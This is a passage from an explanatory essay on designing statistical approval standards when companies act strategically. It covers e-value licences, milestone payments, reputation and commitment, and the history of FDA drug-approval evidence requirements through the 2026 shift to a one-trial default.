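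Every licence that deters useless products has this form, because requiring that a useless product earn at most C on average is the same as requiring that the payout be C times an e-value. An ordinary pass mark is the special case in which the licence pays R for a pass and nothing for a fail, and useless products pass at a rate of C/R.

The regulator can therefore let each company propose its own licence and check only that a useless drug would earn no more on average than the trial's cost, C. Bates and colleagues show that a company that can earn at most R will propose an all-or-nothing test based on the likelihood ratio, which a useless drug passes with probability exactly C/R. The regulator has to know the cost of the trial but not the size of the market.

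For example, suppose a trial costs $10 million, and trial scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 for good drugs and 0 for useless ones.

| What approval is worth to the company | Test it proposes | Good drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5% | 91% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 75% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 46% |

A company with a $10 billion market has no reason to understate it, because asking for the 5% test would get it a licence to earn only $200 million. A company with a $200 million market has no reason to overstate it, because asking for the 0.1% test would raise its risk of failing and gain it nothing.

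Of the menus that keep useless products out, the one containing every e-value attracts the most good senders. It is also the best of these menus for the receiver if the benefit to patients rises in proportion to the company's permitted profit.

American regulators don't limit what a company may earn from an approved drug, which is the obvious objection to the scheme. Bates and colleagues answer that the limit would seldom reduce earnings from a good drug, because evidence multiplies as patients join the trial. If the drug shifts each patient's result by a fifth of a standard deviation, the likelihood ratio typically reaches about 55 after 200 patients and 3,000 after 400. I expect political resistance to be the larger obstacle, since a health agency would have to set profit ceilings.

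### Paying as the evidence comes in

A company can also get around a fixed pass mark by watching its results as they arrive. If it pays once to set up a trial and then keeps enrolling patients until the result looks significant, it will eventually pass a 5% test even with a useless drug. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) work out which contracts still work when companies can do this.

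An *e-process* replaces the e-value. It is a running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 for a useless product, no matter when the company stops. When the company collects its reward once, at the end, a contract deters useless products under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by C is an e-process.

Paying the company along the way is harder, because the evidence can weaken after the regulator has let the company start selling. Chugg and colleagues solve this with milestones, where each payment is made when the evidence reaches a set level. For a useless product, the chance that the evidence ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level is worth at most r/a to the company on average. The contract deters companies with useless products if the values of r/a for all the milestones add up to no more than C.

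Suppose entry costs $10 million. The regulator could let the company earn $40 million when the evidence reaches 10, another $300 million at 100 and another $3 billion at 1,000. Dividing each amount by its threshold gives $4 million, $3 million and $3 million, which add up to the entry cost, so a useless drug can't make a profit on average. The stages also let a good drug reach part of its market early. Regulators who grant conditional approval on interim results do something similar, though they don't do this calculation.

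The company has to decide how to bet on its own drug at each stage, and the best bet could be difficult to calculate. In simulations with milestones, patient companies that followed simple fixed rules earned at least 98% of the best possible amount. An impatient company whose contract paid mostly at the last milestone earned 87% of its best possible amount with the better of two such rules and 63% with the other.

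In Chugg and colleagues' model, the company pays only on entry, whereas real trials cost more with every patient. Bates and colleagues had allowed for a cost at each stage, but only when everyone knew the maximum number of stages in advance.

### Companies that aren't sure

In the models so far, the sender knows whether its product works, but drug companies usually have only an opinion. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) examines what a receiver can infer when such a company applies.

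If the company thinks its product is useless with probability q, it applies when qαR + (1 − q)βR is at least C. Its decision to apply therefore tells the receiver that

q ≤ (βR − C) / [(β − α)R]

Suppose the prize is ten times the cost and the test again passes 80% of good products and 5% of useless ones. A company will apply even if it thinks its product has a 93% chance of being useless. Among approved products from such companies, 47% are useless. Shi and colleagues prove that no lower limit on this share would hold for every population of companies.

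Setting α at C/R is then too lenient. If a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, the receiver breaks even when half of the approved products are useless. When the prize is ten times the cost, an α of 10% is enough if companies know the truth. If they don't, an α of 5.3% keeps the useless share below half, whatever the test's power to detect good products. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm, α has to fall to 1%.

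Tetenov also considered companies that are unsure whether their products work, and still arrived at a threshold of C/R. According to Shi and colleagues, he assumed that the receiver's gain rises with the product's effectiveness, while they count every effective product as equally valuable. A regulator that cares mainly about whether it approves products that work should use the stricter threshold.

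Risk aversion, by contrast, allows a looser threshold. In one of their examples, a company has $20, a trial costs $10 and approval pays $100. A risk-neutral company with a useless product stays out if α is at most 10%. A company with the strongest risk aversion they consider stays out up to about 22%. A receiver that overlooks risk aversion may set α so low that nobody applies.

That can happen without risk aversion too. In another example, the prize is only 2.5 times the cost and the evidence is weak, with good products scoring one standard deviation higher than useless ones. One company in ten thinks its product has a 30% chance of being useless, and the rest put the chance at 80%. Below a false-pass rate of about 10%, even a company certain of its product would lose money by applying, so no company would apply under the usual 5% test. The more confident companies start applying when the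 rate reaches about 16%, and at first 12% of their approved products are useless. The others start at about 32%, and the useless share of approved products jumps from 16% to almost 60%.

### Good products that fail or never reach a trial

A good sender applies if its chance of passing times the prize, βR, is greater than the cost, C. If good products pass a test 80% of the time and useless ones 5% of the time, good products are worth testing when the prize exceeds 1.25 times the cost, and useless ones only when it exceeds 20 times. Suppose the receiver instead requires two independent trials, each of which passes 80% of good products and 2.5% of useless ones. The thresholds then become about 1.6 and 1,600 times the combined cost. Requiring the second trial deters far more bluffing and hardly discourages good products with reasonable markets, but 36% of the good products tested fail, compared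 with 20% under the single test.

When the prize is small, the customary 5% false-pass rate rejects good products unnecessarily. Bates and colleagues give an example with the same weak evidence as above and a prize of five times the cost. A 20% false-pass rate is low enough to keep useless drugs out, and it lets 56% of good ones pass, compared with 26% at the 5% rate.

When the prize is large, deterring useless drugs requires a stricter test, which also rejects more good ones. If the prize is 50 times the cost, α has to fall from 5% to 2%, and the share of good drugs that pass falls from 26% to 15%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the disease. Bates and colleagues use one set of values in which an effective drug for a severe disease does ten times as much good as an ineffective one does harm. The 5% test is then better, even if every useless drug is submitted, unless more than 96% of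 potential drugs are useless. For a milder disease, where the good is only four-sevenths of the harm, the stricter test is better once 56% are useless.

The maximin rule ignores these differences because it is designed for the worst mix of senders. It suits a regulator who knows nothing about the actual mix, but one with even a rough idea of it can often do better, as Tetenov's earlier result on continuous quality suggested.

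Regulators also have trouble noticing this loss because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, a receiver sees the good products that fail its test but not those whose makers never apply. Relaxing the standard can even raise the failure rate among the good products that are tested. This happened in one of their simulations, where most good products were only slightly better than the existing treatment. The looser standard brought many of these into trials, where they often failed. The total share of good products missed, including those never submitted, still fell, but a regulator judging by its own records would have thought the change was a mistake.

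### Senders who can hide how precise their evidence could be

Entry costs don't help the receiver screen senders who can produce evidence for free and don't know the answer themselves. These senders may instead have private information about how good a test they can run. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a receiver who can verify any test the sender offers but can't tell whether the sender had a better one.

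In their example, the receiver wants to approve good projects and reject bad ones, and considers both mistakes equally serious. Most projects are bad. Each sender wants approval whether its project is good or bad. It has a most accurate test and can also run any less informative version of that test.

Suppose 20% of projects are good. Half of the senders have a perfect test, and half have one that gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the receiver knew which test each sender had, it would require each sender to use its best test and approve every positive result. The perfect test would be positive 20% of the time and the 85% test 29% of the time, because the 85% test also passes some bad projects. Senders with the perfect test would win fewer approvals, so they have a reason to hide it.

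Without commitment, the receiver approves whenever a project is at least as likely to be good as bad. A sender with a perfect test can make it less accurate, letting enough bad projects pass with the good ones that a passing project has exactly a 50% chance of being good. This sender wins approval 40% of the time. The sender with the 85% test can do the same and win approval 34% of the time. In both cases, the receiver is no better off than if it had rejected everyone.

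Gan and Li show that the best rule combines a quota with a minimum standard. The receiver promises each sender a fixed chance of approval, fills that quota starting with the strongest results, and never approves a project that is more likely to be bad than good. When every sender has the same quota, hiding a better test brings no extra approvals. In the table, the receiver's gain counts 1 for each good project approved and −1 for each bad one, averaged over all projects.

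| Rule | Approved, 85% test | Approved, perfect test | Receiver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 34% | 40% | 0 |
| Approve only on certain proof | 0% | 20% | 0.100 |
| Quota of 20%, minimum standard of 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.117 |
| Receiver knows each sender's best test | 29% | 20% | 0.125 |

A harsh standard on its own does fairly well, because it stops senders with a perfect test from blurring that test. But it excludes everyone with the 85% test, whose evidence is still useful. The quota keeps these senders in. If fewer than about 15% of senders had a perfect test, the best quota would rise to 29%, and the receiver would accept some blurring in order to reject fewer positive results from the others.

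The minimum standard in this rule is just the cutoff the receiver would choose anyway after seeing the evidence, so applying it requires no commitment. Sticking to the quota does. A 20% quota means turning down nearly a third of the positive results from the 85% test, even though each of those projects has a 59% chance of being good.

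## Whether the receiver keeps to its standard: theory, and drug approval since 1938

Gan and Li's quota obliges the receiver to turn down projects that are probably good. Every rule that relies on commitment has a similar problem, because once senders have responded, the receiver would do better by breaking the rule.

A receiver that accepts a sender who is good with probability p gains pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above the ex post cutoff. A receiver whose standard is harsher than the cutoff therefore gains by accepting senders between the two, and one whose standard is more lenient gains by rejecting them. The receiver's *temptation* is the total of these gains.

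In the two-type example, with an application cost of 0.10, a pass mark of 1.28 keeps every bad sender away but fails 23.6% of the good ones. The receiver would gain 0.118 per potential sender by accepting those good senders too. The promise to reject them adds only 0.041 to its payoff, so a receiver that would never face another sender would break the promise.

Suppose instead that a new group of senders arrives each round, and that nobody believes the receiver again once it has accepted an applicant who failed. Let δ be the weight the receiver gives the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the promise pays if

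temptation ≤ (benefit of the promise per round) × δ / (1 − δ)

| Cost of applying | Pass mark | Benefit of the promise | Temptation | Smallest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.041 | 0.118 | 0.74 |
| 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.021 | 0.138 | 0.87 |
| 0.07 | 1.48 | 0.009 | 0.150 | 0.95 |

When applying is cheap, more good senders fail to meet the standard, so the receiver has more to gain by relenting, and its promise to keep the standard is worth less. The receiver is also more tempted to relent when more is at stake in each good case, and when the standard deters more bad senders, because accepting the next applicant is then safer.

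A receiver that commits to a lenient standard is later tempted to tighten it. Henry and Ottaviani's evaluator promises to approve a drug at a belief of 79% but would then prefer to wait for 90%. This breach is easier to police, because a company denied its promised approval will complain. When a receiver relaxes a harsh standard, the sender who benefits has no reason to object, and the senders who stayed away may never find out.

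### Reputation

The threat of losing all credibility works only if senders expect it. They might equally expect the receiver to relent every time, in which case it has no reputation to protect. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) sets out a 1988 result by Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin. A patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents can end up with a wide range of payoffs, some of them poor, if everybody knows the player's preferences.

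*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) ruled out the poor outcomes by assuming that senders see a small chance μ that the receiver is unbending and will keep to its standard whatever the temptation. An ordinary receiver can then imitate an unbending one. If senders thought the receiver would keep to the standard this round with probability π, and it does, Bayes' rule divides their estimate of the probability that it is unbending by π.

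The estimate can't rise above 1, so there can be at most ln μ / ln π rounds in which senders put the chance of the receiver keeping to its standard at π or less.

For example, suppose the receiver adopts a mark of 1.4, senders see a 1% chance that it is unbending, and they expect any other receiver to use a mark of 1. A bad sender applies only if it thinks the chance of facing the higher mark is below about 75%. This can happen in at most 16 rounds. The receiver gets 0.322 in those rounds and 0.363 once the bad senders stay away, so its average payoff is at least

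δ¹⁶ × 0.363 + (1 − δ¹⁶) × 0.322

If δ is 0.99, this bound is 0.357, compared with 0.341 for a receiver who makes no promise. If δ is 0.9, the bound is 0.330, so building a reputation may not be worthwhile. As δ approaches 1, the bound approaches the full value of committing to that mark.

A receiver that must convince senders it will keep to its standard should also set a higher standard than one bound by law. A standard of 1.30 would deter bad senders who were certain the receiver would enforce it, but even slight doubt makes applying worthwhile, so convincing them could take up to 86 rounds. With δ at 0.99, the receiver's guaranteed payoff is then 0.351, less than with a standard of 1.4.

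Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when the players don't move at the same time, because different strategies may then look identical. A receiver with a harsh standard can show that it will keep to it each time a good sender narrowly fails, but a receiver that wants to be known as lenient may have no chance to show this if senders think it is too strict and don't apply.

According to *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, a sufficiently patient player facing a single opponent can exploit a small doubt to get nearly the full value of commitment, but several long-lived opponents can severely limit this power. Large drug companies deal with the same regulator for decades, so the model of short-lived senders fits them poorly.

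### Handing over the decision, or hiding the score

A receiver can also delegate the decision to an agent who is more averse to accepting bad senders than the receiver is. Even the strictest agent would accept everyone if every applicant were good, so some bad senders will always apply. But a strict agent has reason to keep a high standard even when fewer of them apply. The table applies this to the same example, with an application cost of 0.10.

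| Who decides | Pass mark | Bad senders who apply | Receiver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, seeing exact scores | 1.00 | 100% | 0.341 |
| Agent who counts a bad acceptance 1.5 times as heavily | 1.20 | 100% | 0.336 |
| Agent who counts it 3 times as heavily | 1.28 | 59% | 0.353 |
| Agent who counts it 10 times as heavily | 1.28 | 18% | 0.373 |
| Receiver, told only "pass" or "fail" | 1.28 | 26% | 0.369 |
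| Receiver bound by law | 1.28 | 0% | 0.382 |

An agent only slightly stricter than the receiver makes matters worse, because it fails more good senders without deterring any bad ones. If the receiver can't overrule the agent, a much stricter one achieves most of what a binding law would.

An agent who suits one market may not suit another. If applying cost only 0.001, the agent who counts a bad acceptance ten times as heavily would set a mark of 2.15. Every bad sender would still apply, and the receiver would get 0.212 instead of 0.341.

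In the fifth row of the table, an intermediary sees the exact score and reports only whether it reached 1.28. A receiver who knew the scores would be tempted to accept near misses, since a score just below 1.28 is 1.76 times as likely to come from a good sender as from a bad one. But a good sender is only about a quarter as likely as a bad one to fail, so a receiver who knows only that a sender failed is willing to reject it as long as at least 26 bad senders apply for every 100 good ones.

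*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) examines a policymaker who can gain by committing to use data less than it would later like, because senders manipulate data that carry too much weight. It compares this with a 2020 model by Ball, in which senders differ in how well they can game each of several measures. Ball's intermediary commits to a formula that combines the measures into one score, and the receiver then makes the decision that looks best given the score. The receiver doesn't need to commit to anything, but the intermediary must stick to its formula and keep the underlying measures from the receiver.

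A weaker device is for the receiver to publish its standard before senders spend any money. The receiver can still change its mind, but outsiders can compare its decision with the standard, and its reputation depends on that comparison. A pass mark is easier to compare with a decision than a promise to require "strong" evidence.

### Plans that bind only some of the time

Most receivers are only partly bound by their standard. Suppose the receiver in the example usually keeps to its mark but sometimes makes an exception and accepts whoever has applied. If it makes an exception 1% of the time, it needs a mark of 1.34 to keep bad senders out, and its expected payoff is 0.375. At 5%, the mark has to rise to 1.62 and the payoff falls to 0.333, less than it would get with no promise. At 10%, no mark is high enough, because the chance of an exception is enough to cover a bad sender's cost of applying.

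*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) describes a setting where partial commitment is an advantage. The sender has no evidence, only claims it can make without penalty, and wants the receiver to choose as high an action as possible on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver announces a plan that binds with some probability. If it doesn't bind, the receiver does what looks best. Iakovlev judges each plan by its guarantee, the receiver's payoff in the worst equilibrium.

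A plan that always binds guarantees no more than ignoring the sender would. If one claim led to a better result for the sender on average, every sender would make it. The plan must therefore make the sender indifferent between claims, and an indifferent sender could answer at random. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor scores a bank that has a 40% chance of having high standards. The best binding plan could give the auditor a payoff of 0.667, but it guarantees only 0.6, which the auditor could get by giving every bank a score of zero.

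Suppose the plan binds half the time, and sets the action at 0 after a claim of "low" and 1 after a claim of "high". Senders will use both claims only if they are equally attractive. The plan's action is a full point higher after "high", so when the receiver is free to choose, its action must be a full point higher after "low". The receiver will choose this way only if it is certain that "low" comes from high-quality senders and "high" from low-quality senders, which means the claims fully reveal quality.

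However, the plan makes exactly the wrong decision whenever it binds. A plan that binds more often needs a smaller gap between its two actions (one-ninth of a point if it binds 90% of the time), so each wrong decision does less damage. Iakovlev finds that the best guarantee comes from a plan that binds in most cases but not all.

The argument excludes equilibria in which all senders make the same claim, and it holds only if claims cost nothing to make. If senders must instead take a costly test, the receiver can raise its standard slightly and give every low-quality sender a definite reason to stay away. Letting the receiver depart from that standard then mostly weakens the deterrent.

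Commitment is also easier to verify if the rule doesn't depend on the receiver's prior opinion. *Prior-Free Predictions for Persuasion* (Gao and Luo, 2025) studies a sender who can run any test for free and a receiver who announces in advance how it will respond. The paper looks for rules that lead to the same decision about each type, whatever people believed beforehand. Under such rules, the receiver responds only to the belief that the evidence produces, rewards tests that reveal everything, and punishes vague results as severely as possible.

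The harsh rule in Gan and Li's example, under which the receiver accepts only conclusive proof, is of this kind. If every sender had a perfect test, the receiver would accept exactly the good projects, whether they made up 10% of the total or 30%. An outsider could then check the receiver's decisions without knowing what it had expected.

### Receivers who compete

A strict receiver may lose its senders to an easier one. In the two-type example, suppose a second receiver accepts scores of 1 and each sender can apply to only one receiver. Good senders pass 84.1% of the time at the easier receiver and 76.4% at the strict one, so everyone goes to the easier one. The strict receiver would keep the good senders only if its acceptance were worth at least 10% more than the easier one's.

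Keeping to a standard may be worth more if other people treat acceptance as evidence. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 model of forum shopping, the owner of a technology chooses the most sympathetic certifier whose approval will still persuade users. An owner with an obviously strong technology can use a sympathetic certifier, while one with a weaker case needs approval from a strict one. Strict certifiers can therefore survive, although they don't necessarily attract the best senders.

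A licence limits this competition because a seller can't trade in a country without that country's approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has that protection, but its standard has changed for other reasons.

### The FDA from 1938 to 1997

In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, Congress first required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The law set no standard of evidence for whether a drug worked. In 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress added a requirement for "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

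The 1962 law changed the standard openly and for every company. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. A harsh standard should reduce the number of new drugs, but it matters which ones disappeared. Peltzman argued that the law had removed few ineffective drugs, because doctors had already learned to avoid most of them. Other economists attributed part of the decline to a shortage of promising research.

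The statute uses the plural "investigations", which was usually read to mean that a company needed two successful trials. Because the statute didn't specify two, the FDA could depart from that number without asking Congress. According to the FDA's announcement of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft of its advice to companies, Congress amended the law in 1997 so that one trial could be enough if the company also had "confirmatory evidence". The FDA issued guidance in 1998 with examples of what would count.

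By then, the FDA had made two exceptions by regulation. In 1988 it said it would use broad scientific judgement in applying the standard to drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases, especially those with no satisfactory treatment. This need not mean that it gave in to temptation, because the agency stated the exception in advance, and the ex post cutoff is lower when patients have no alternative, since a drug that works then does more good.

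The second exception, in 1992, was *accelerated approval*. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that predicts a benefit to patients but isn't one itself. The company must then confirm the benefit after the drug goes on sale. This postpones the commitment problem, because if the company fails to confirm the benefit, the regulator has to be willing to withdraw a drug that patients are already taking.

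Much of the evidence from surrogate endpoints has come through regular rather than accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study covering two decades of adult cancer drugs. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. Unlike accelerated approval, regular approval doesn't require the company to confirm the drug's benefit afterward, so companies often used this weaker form of evidence without the safeguard designed for it.

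### Breakthrough drugs and aducanumab

In 2012, Congress created the breakthrough designation for drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatments. Companies that receive it get more advice and attention from the FDA while they plan their trials. The designation did not change the legal standard for approval, but it can affect the evidence a company produces, because the FDA may agree early to a smaller or faster trial.

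The approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is closer to a waiver of the standard for a single drug. Biogen stopped its two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, and later found that the full data favoured the drug in one of them. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, although a committee of outside advisers had judged the evidence of effectiveness inadequate.

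The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The agency therefore broke no written rule. But the company had run its trials to show a clinical benefit, and the agency switched to an easier test after seeing the results. A company planning its next trial could reasonably infer that its drug might still be approved after a disappointing result.

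Medicare, the public insurer that covers most Americans with Alzheimer's disease, then acted as a second receiver with a stricter standard. In 2022 it decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Sales stayed very low, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. An insurer's refusal to pay makes an approval based on weak evidence less valuable, so it can deter bad senders even when the regulator relaxes its standard.

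### One trial instead of two

The number of studies behind each approval had been falling for years before the FDA changed its stated policy. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the number per approval declined steadily. From 2017, the most common number was one. Industry paid for a growing share of the studies. Kaplan's count doesn't show whether the drugs became worse, but companies could see that a second trial was often unnecessary.

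In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, their article took the place of an official policy document. The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *One and Done* that the law had not required two trials since 1997. In *FDA emphasizes study quality in shift to one-trial default for drug approval*, Conti and Pagliarulo described the announcement as formalising existing practice and asked whether the agency's review divisions would apply it consistently.

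The revised draft guidance followed in June. Two law firms, Arnold & Porter (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026) and Latham & Watkins (*FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026), read it as making the former exception the normal route. A company can still choose to run two trials, and the agency can still recommend a second, for instance when the first leaves out some of the patients likely to take the drug.

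Under the draft, the FDA generally expects a company with one trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence or a highly persuasive trial. Controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease would count as strong confirmatory evidence. A highly persuasive trial has a clinically important outcome, such as survival, and results that hold up across different groups of patients. For such a trial, the early research that justified running it may be enough confirmation.

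Whether requiring one trial instead of two lowers the standard depends on how strong the one result must be. If the agency dropped the second trial and kept the usual 2.5% false-pass rate, testing a useless drug would be profitable once the prize exceeded 40 times the cost, instead of 1,600 times.

A single trial can be as strict as two if the agency raises the pass mark. Suppose each of two trials would pass 80% of good drugs, so that 64% pass both. One trial with as many patients as the two combined, and the same overall false-pass rate of 0.0625%, would pass 77% of good drugs. However, any flaw in the single trial's design would affect all the evidence. The FDA makes a similar point about two identical trials, and considers two trials of different designs potentially more persuasive.

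The draft makes the appropriate significance level depend on how likely it seemed, before the trial, that the drug would work, rather than setting such a pass mark. It warns that 2.5% may be too loose for an unpromising drug. For example, if a trial passes 80% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones, about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless when half of those tested work, but about 22% are useless when only a tenth work.

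This reasoning leads to something close to an ex post cutoff, since it takes the share of useless drugs as given. A standard that varies with the agency's opinion of each drug is also harder for outsiders to check, because they may not be able to tell whether a generous decision is an exception to the standard or reflects an optimistic reading of the biology. The draft asks companies to discuss a single-trial plan with the agency before the trial begins, which gives each company some advance notice of the standard it will face. The agency's decision still depends on its review, and the guidance won't bind the agency even after it is finalized.

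Only the statutory part of the standard has lasted. The law still requires substantial evidence for all drugs, and even a company with one trial must provide some confirmation. The FDA removed an earlier discussion of when a single trial could be equivalent to two, because it might have confused companies about the need for confirmation.

In October, the agency went further and announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases. Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, quoted an analyst who said the plan might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". A published exception can reassure a company with a good drug that its trial is worth paying for, but it can also reassure a company with a poor one.

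Most of the people who made these promises have left. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Sara Brenner was to replace him, also as acting commissioner. According to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, some analysts think the agency will have no full-time chief for the rest of the president's term. The agency is long-lived, but a leader who expects to stay only months has little reason to refuse a popular approval for the sake of applications that will arrive years later.

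There is little direct evidence so far on how companies have responded to the one-trial default. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 trade column in Clinical Supply Leader, advises them to rethink how they run the trial, including their stocks of trial drugs, contracts and plans for regulators in other countries, because so much now depends on it. No one will know whether the default also changes which drugs companies choose to test until the trials they are now planning produce results.
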